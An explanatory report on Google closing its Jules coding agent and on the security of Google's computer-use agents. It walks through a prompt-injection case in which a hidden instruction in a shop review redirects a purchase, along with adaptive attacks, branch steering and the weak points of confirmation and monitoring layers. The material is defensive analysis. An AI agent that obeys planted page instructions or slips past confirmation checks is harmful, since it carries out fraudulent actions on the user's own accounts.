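On October 29, 2026, less than two years after the first preview, Google announced that it would gradually shut Jules down. In its post on X, quoted in Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026), Google described Jules as "an experiment to learn how asynchronous coding agents can help developers ship faster".

Google said it was closing Jules because it wanted to build a single product. It was working on bringing what it had learned from Jules into Antigravity, its platform for developing software with AI agents. According to the full statement, published in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026), users would then have both background agents running on remote computers and a development environment built around agents. The statement did not include a closing date.

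24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechRadar, suggested competition from OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot as one possible reason for the closure. It noted that Google had not disclosed usage statistics, so outsiders can't tell whether Jules was losing users. It also described an export tool that let users save their settings, scheduled tasks and past sessions, including the plans, activity logs and code changes.

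Google's other decisions that year fit its explanation. Antigravity, launched in November 2025, gained a new desktop app, a command-line tool and a kit for building custom agents at Google's developer conference in May 2026, as The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026) reported. On June 18, Google stopped serving individual users of Gemini Code Assist, its coding assistant for editors, and Gemini CLI, its older command-line agent. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs them to Antigravity as well. Competition could still have been one reason for combining the products, since a company with several overlapping coding tools has to divide its staff and users among them.

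By late November, Antigravity already did several things Jules had done. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) covers a command for planning a task before the agent starts, ways to run several agents at once, and a browser agent that tests web pages.

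## Security risks and Google's published protections

Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may work in a browser where the user is logged in to a shop, a bank or an email account. If the agent places a bad order, the order comes from the customer's own account, so the shop has little reason to question it.

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) explained in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that this is hard to prevent because a language model receives the user's request and a web page's text in the same prompt, and current models do not rigorously separate the two. An agent that works in a loop also reads new material at every step, so each step is another chance for an attack to succeed or for a small error to grow.

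Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong Mike.

### Three categories of risk

In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google DeepMind listed three categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, which includes indirect prompt injection
- honest mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or taking a step that the user can't undo
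- harmful or sensitive output, such as hateful text or somebody's personal information

Google's launch post from the same day divides the risks differently, into misuse by users, unexpected model behavior, and prompt injections and scams on the web. It separates malicious users from malicious websites, which the card groups together, and has no category for harmful output. The post's division is more useful for judging the protections, because asking the user to confirm an action may stop a malicious website, but a malicious user will simply agree.

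### Following one purchase

Suppose a man asks an agent built on Google's model to buy a rice cooker for less than $80. One review on the shop's page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to send orders to a different address.

The model's training is the first protection. Google DeepMind trained the model to recognize high-stakes actions, such as making purchases, downloading files and sending messages. Google also trained Gemini to ignore planted instructions. Training makes the right behavior more likely but can't guarantee it, so the model might still change the address.

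The developer can add system instructions, which the model receives along with the user's request. A sample in Google's developer guide tells the agent to fill in all the necessary forms but stop for permission before the final click, such as "Confirm Purchase". This is a sensible place to stop, because the user can check the complete order. The weakness is that the model that has to follow this instruction also reads the planted review.

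The per-step safety service runs outside the model and checks each action the model proposes. It can allow the action, require confirmation or block it. The current version has seven policy categories, including financial transactions, messages, new accounts and legal agreements. Placing the order is a financial transaction, so the service should require confirmation for that click. The earlier click that changed the delivery address might not fit any category. Google DeepMind gave no error rate for the service in the model card.

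Díaz and colleagues described a stricter check, a "policy engine" that applies fixed rules. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Such rules are predictable and easy to test, but they take little account of context. The rice cooker costs less than $100, so under this example the order would go to the wrong address without the engine asking the user. In a shorter summary of the work, also titled *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) called the framework "aspirational", so it is better evidence of Google's aims than of what each product did.

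The safety service also relies on the developer's program to enforce its decisions, which arrive as labels on proposed actions. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* warns that the terms of service forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation, and its sample program waits for the user to answer yes or no. The sample function in the Gemini developer guide, however, prints the reason for the stop and continues without waiting for an answer. It is presumably a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the program would approve every action that needed confirmation.

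Developers can also turn off some of the policies. Google's example does this for an agent that archives old log files. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a record of changes to the documentation, includes a June 2026 warning that turning off a policy may not stop every confirmation request, so the program still has to handle them.

At the confirmation step, the man can stop the attack if the program shows him the delivery address and he reads it. But people may approve without reading, which Tallam and Miller (2025) called "prompt fatigue" in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. They recommended asking only about riskier actions. Google's sample instructions require permission to accept a cookie banner, log in to an account and complete a purchase, so an order from a new shop could produce three requests. By the third, the man may be approving out of habit.

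Isolation limits the damage if everything else fails. Google advises developers to run the agent in a virtual machine, a similar sealed environment or a browser profile with limited permissions, and to restrict which websites it can visit. These measures help protect the man's own files but not his order, because the order takes effect at the shop, outside the virtual machine, and the agent must be allowed to visit the shop's website to place it.

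### The CAPTCHA correction

In its launch post, Google named bypassing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, as a risky action that developers could prevent. A sample response in Google Cloud's documentation shows the model reaching a CAPTCHA and asking the user to complete it.

On the day of the launch, Willison (2025) tried a demo hosted by Browserbase and saw what looked like Gemini solving Google's own CAPTCHA to run a search. Willison wrote a post about it, then learned that Browserbase's built-in CAPTCHA solver had completed the CAPTCHA while Gemini was still reasoning about solving it. Willison withdrew the claim, deleted several social media posts and linked to the retraction.

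The episode is therefore not evidence that Gemini bypassed a CAPTCHA, nor does it show that Gemini would have left the puzzle to the user. It also illustrates a limit of the per-step safety service, which checks the actions the model proposes but not those the surrounding software takes on its own.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Google's white paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* examines how to make the model itself more resistant to attack. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) summarizes the work. The researchers built an automated system that repeatedly attacked Gemini with planted instructions, and used it to test several defenses. These included spotlighting, which directs the model to prioritize the user's instructions over outside text, and self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own work for signs of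 an attack.

These defenses greatly reduced the success of simple, fixed attacks, but they were much less effective when the attacking system could adapt to them. The adaptive test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, since anyone with access to a public model can try many versions of an attack before planting one on a website.

The team then fine-tuned Gemini on attacks that the automated system had generated, training it to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's original request. Google DeepMind reported that this lowered the attack success rate without significantly harming performance on normal tasks, but cautioned that no model is completely immune.

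### Separating the plan from the page

Another approach is to accept that planted text will sometimes fool a model and to limit what the model can do when that happens. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, Google DeepMind's system for doing this.

CaMeL uses two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the delivery date in a shop's latest email and add it to a calendar:

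1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and creates a calendar entry.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the date. It can't use any tools.
3. The software running the program labels the date as coming from an email. Before each action, it checks such labels against a security policy.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards mail. CaMeL protects the list of steps more reliably than the information that passes through them, so the sender could still supply a false date.

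According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. They also wrote that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, needs a policy for every tool and treats every user request as trusted.

Later papers have been fairly positive about CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as substantially more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting and two other defenses, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls it promising but criticizes its policies as "temporally local", meaning roughly that they check one step at a time, which makes it hard to set rules for a whole task.

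Computer use is a harder case because an agent normally has to see the screen to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. For the rice cooker, a plan might include separate branches for pages with and without a cookie banner. While the program runs, a quarantined model reports what is on the screen, and the program follows the matching branch.

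The plans become much longer, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models. Even the best result probably loses too much performance for most consumer products, despite the added security. Some smaller open models performed better with the new design, by up to 19%.

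Foerster and colleagues also found a remaining weakness they call "branch steering". An attacker can mislead the model that reads the screen so that the program takes the wrong branch, but can't add a step to the plan. Security policies help less here than with email, because an instruction to send a message has a clear meaning, while a click at a certain position could do almost anything, depending on what is on the screen.

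### Chrome's layered design

Google used part of this idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the protections for the browser's agent. Parker acknowledged that the main model is inherently vulnerable to injection because it still reads web pages while it plans. Chrome therefore adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal.

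The critic sees only a description of the action, not the unfiltered page, so instructions planted in a review can't reach it directly. If the main model tried to add a gift card to the rice cooker order, the critic could veto the step. It would probably have more trouble stopping the main model from choosing a bad rice cooker because of a fake review, since the user did ask for a rice cooker.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. In the full design, the agent may only read some sites but may read and act on others. A shopping agent could read a recipe on one site and fill a cart on another, but it couldn't open an unrelated site where the user was logged in. The first version kept only the list of sites the agent could act on. Chrome also requires any web address the model writes to be a known public one, because an address can carry private information to whoever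 runs the site.

The user must approve visits to certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and any use of a saved password, which the model never sees. The agent is also supposed to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. The bank check uses a fixed list, so it is more dependable than the purchase check. For purchases, Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause".

Another model scans every page for injections, although Parker cautioned that it can't catch everything. Google tests the whole system with automatically generated malicious websites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Google uses the attack success rate to guide its engineers, but Parker did not give the rate.

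### Changes in 2026

When Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, it added adversarial training specifically for computer use. Quiros also announced two optional safeguards for businesses. One requires confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops a task when it detects an injection.

According to Google's current guide, the injection detector scans screenshots for hidden instructions and blocks the agent if it finds any. It is off by default, although Google turns it on in many of its own code examples. False alarms may be one reason for the default. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless screenshots, a task with 50 screenshots would have about a 40% chance of stopping unnecessarily. Google's real false-alarm rate could be much lower. Still, the least careful developers are the least likely to turn the detector on, even though they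 need it most.

The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* criticized Google for making both safeguards optional and for publishing no research or test results to support its claims about the new training. The first criticism applies more to the detector than to the confirmations. The guide calls the confirmation policies built in and explains how to disable them, which suggests that they are on by default.

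In August, Google also released an example customer-service agent that handles returns. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, software outside the model checks its actions and can block dangerous requests, in case someone has manipulated the model.

### What Google disclosed

The model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use describes the protections but does not report how often prompt injections succeeded against them. This is a serious omission for a product that reads untrusted pages, especially since the card reports task-completion scores to a tenth of a percentage point. Google's white paper can't supply the missing rate because it came out five months before the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list that includes models from as late as mid-2026, shows no update to the card since its publication on October 7, 2025.

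There is a case for withholding some details, since a full account of successful attacks would help attackers. An overall attack success rate would reveal much less and would let developers judge how closely to supervise their agents.

For general safety, the card relies on Google's evaluations of the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite promising governments to be open about its models' abilities and risks. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card was available by October, but AI Agent Index's *Gemini* notes that Google did not give absolute numbers for some safety tests. The index also found that Google mentioned outside testers of the Gemini app without naming them.

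Google DeepMind also exempted the computer-use model from assessment under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for severe risks from its most capable models. According to the model card, it did so because developers can use the model only through the computer-use tool, which limits it to controlling browsers and mobile apps.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the loss of human control over AI. It requires an assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model, and again when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better. Google could have argued that it had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro and that adding computer use did not make the model much more dangerous in these areas.

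The argument Google did give is weaker. A browser gives access to email, payment services and much of the other software people use, so it is not a narrow tool. The framework also states that assessments will "necessarily involve" evaluating agency and tool use, and Google had trained the new model to improve at both.

The model card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), does include a frontier safety assessment. Google published the card a month before it added computer use to the model. The assessment relies mainly on tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any of the framework's critical levels. Google also ran cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash, because earlier models in the series had reached a warning threshold, and found that it remained below the critical level.

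Even a full assessment of the 2025 model under the framework would not have supplied the missing injection rate, because the framework covers severe, large-scale harm. A purchase sent to the wrong address is well below that threshold.
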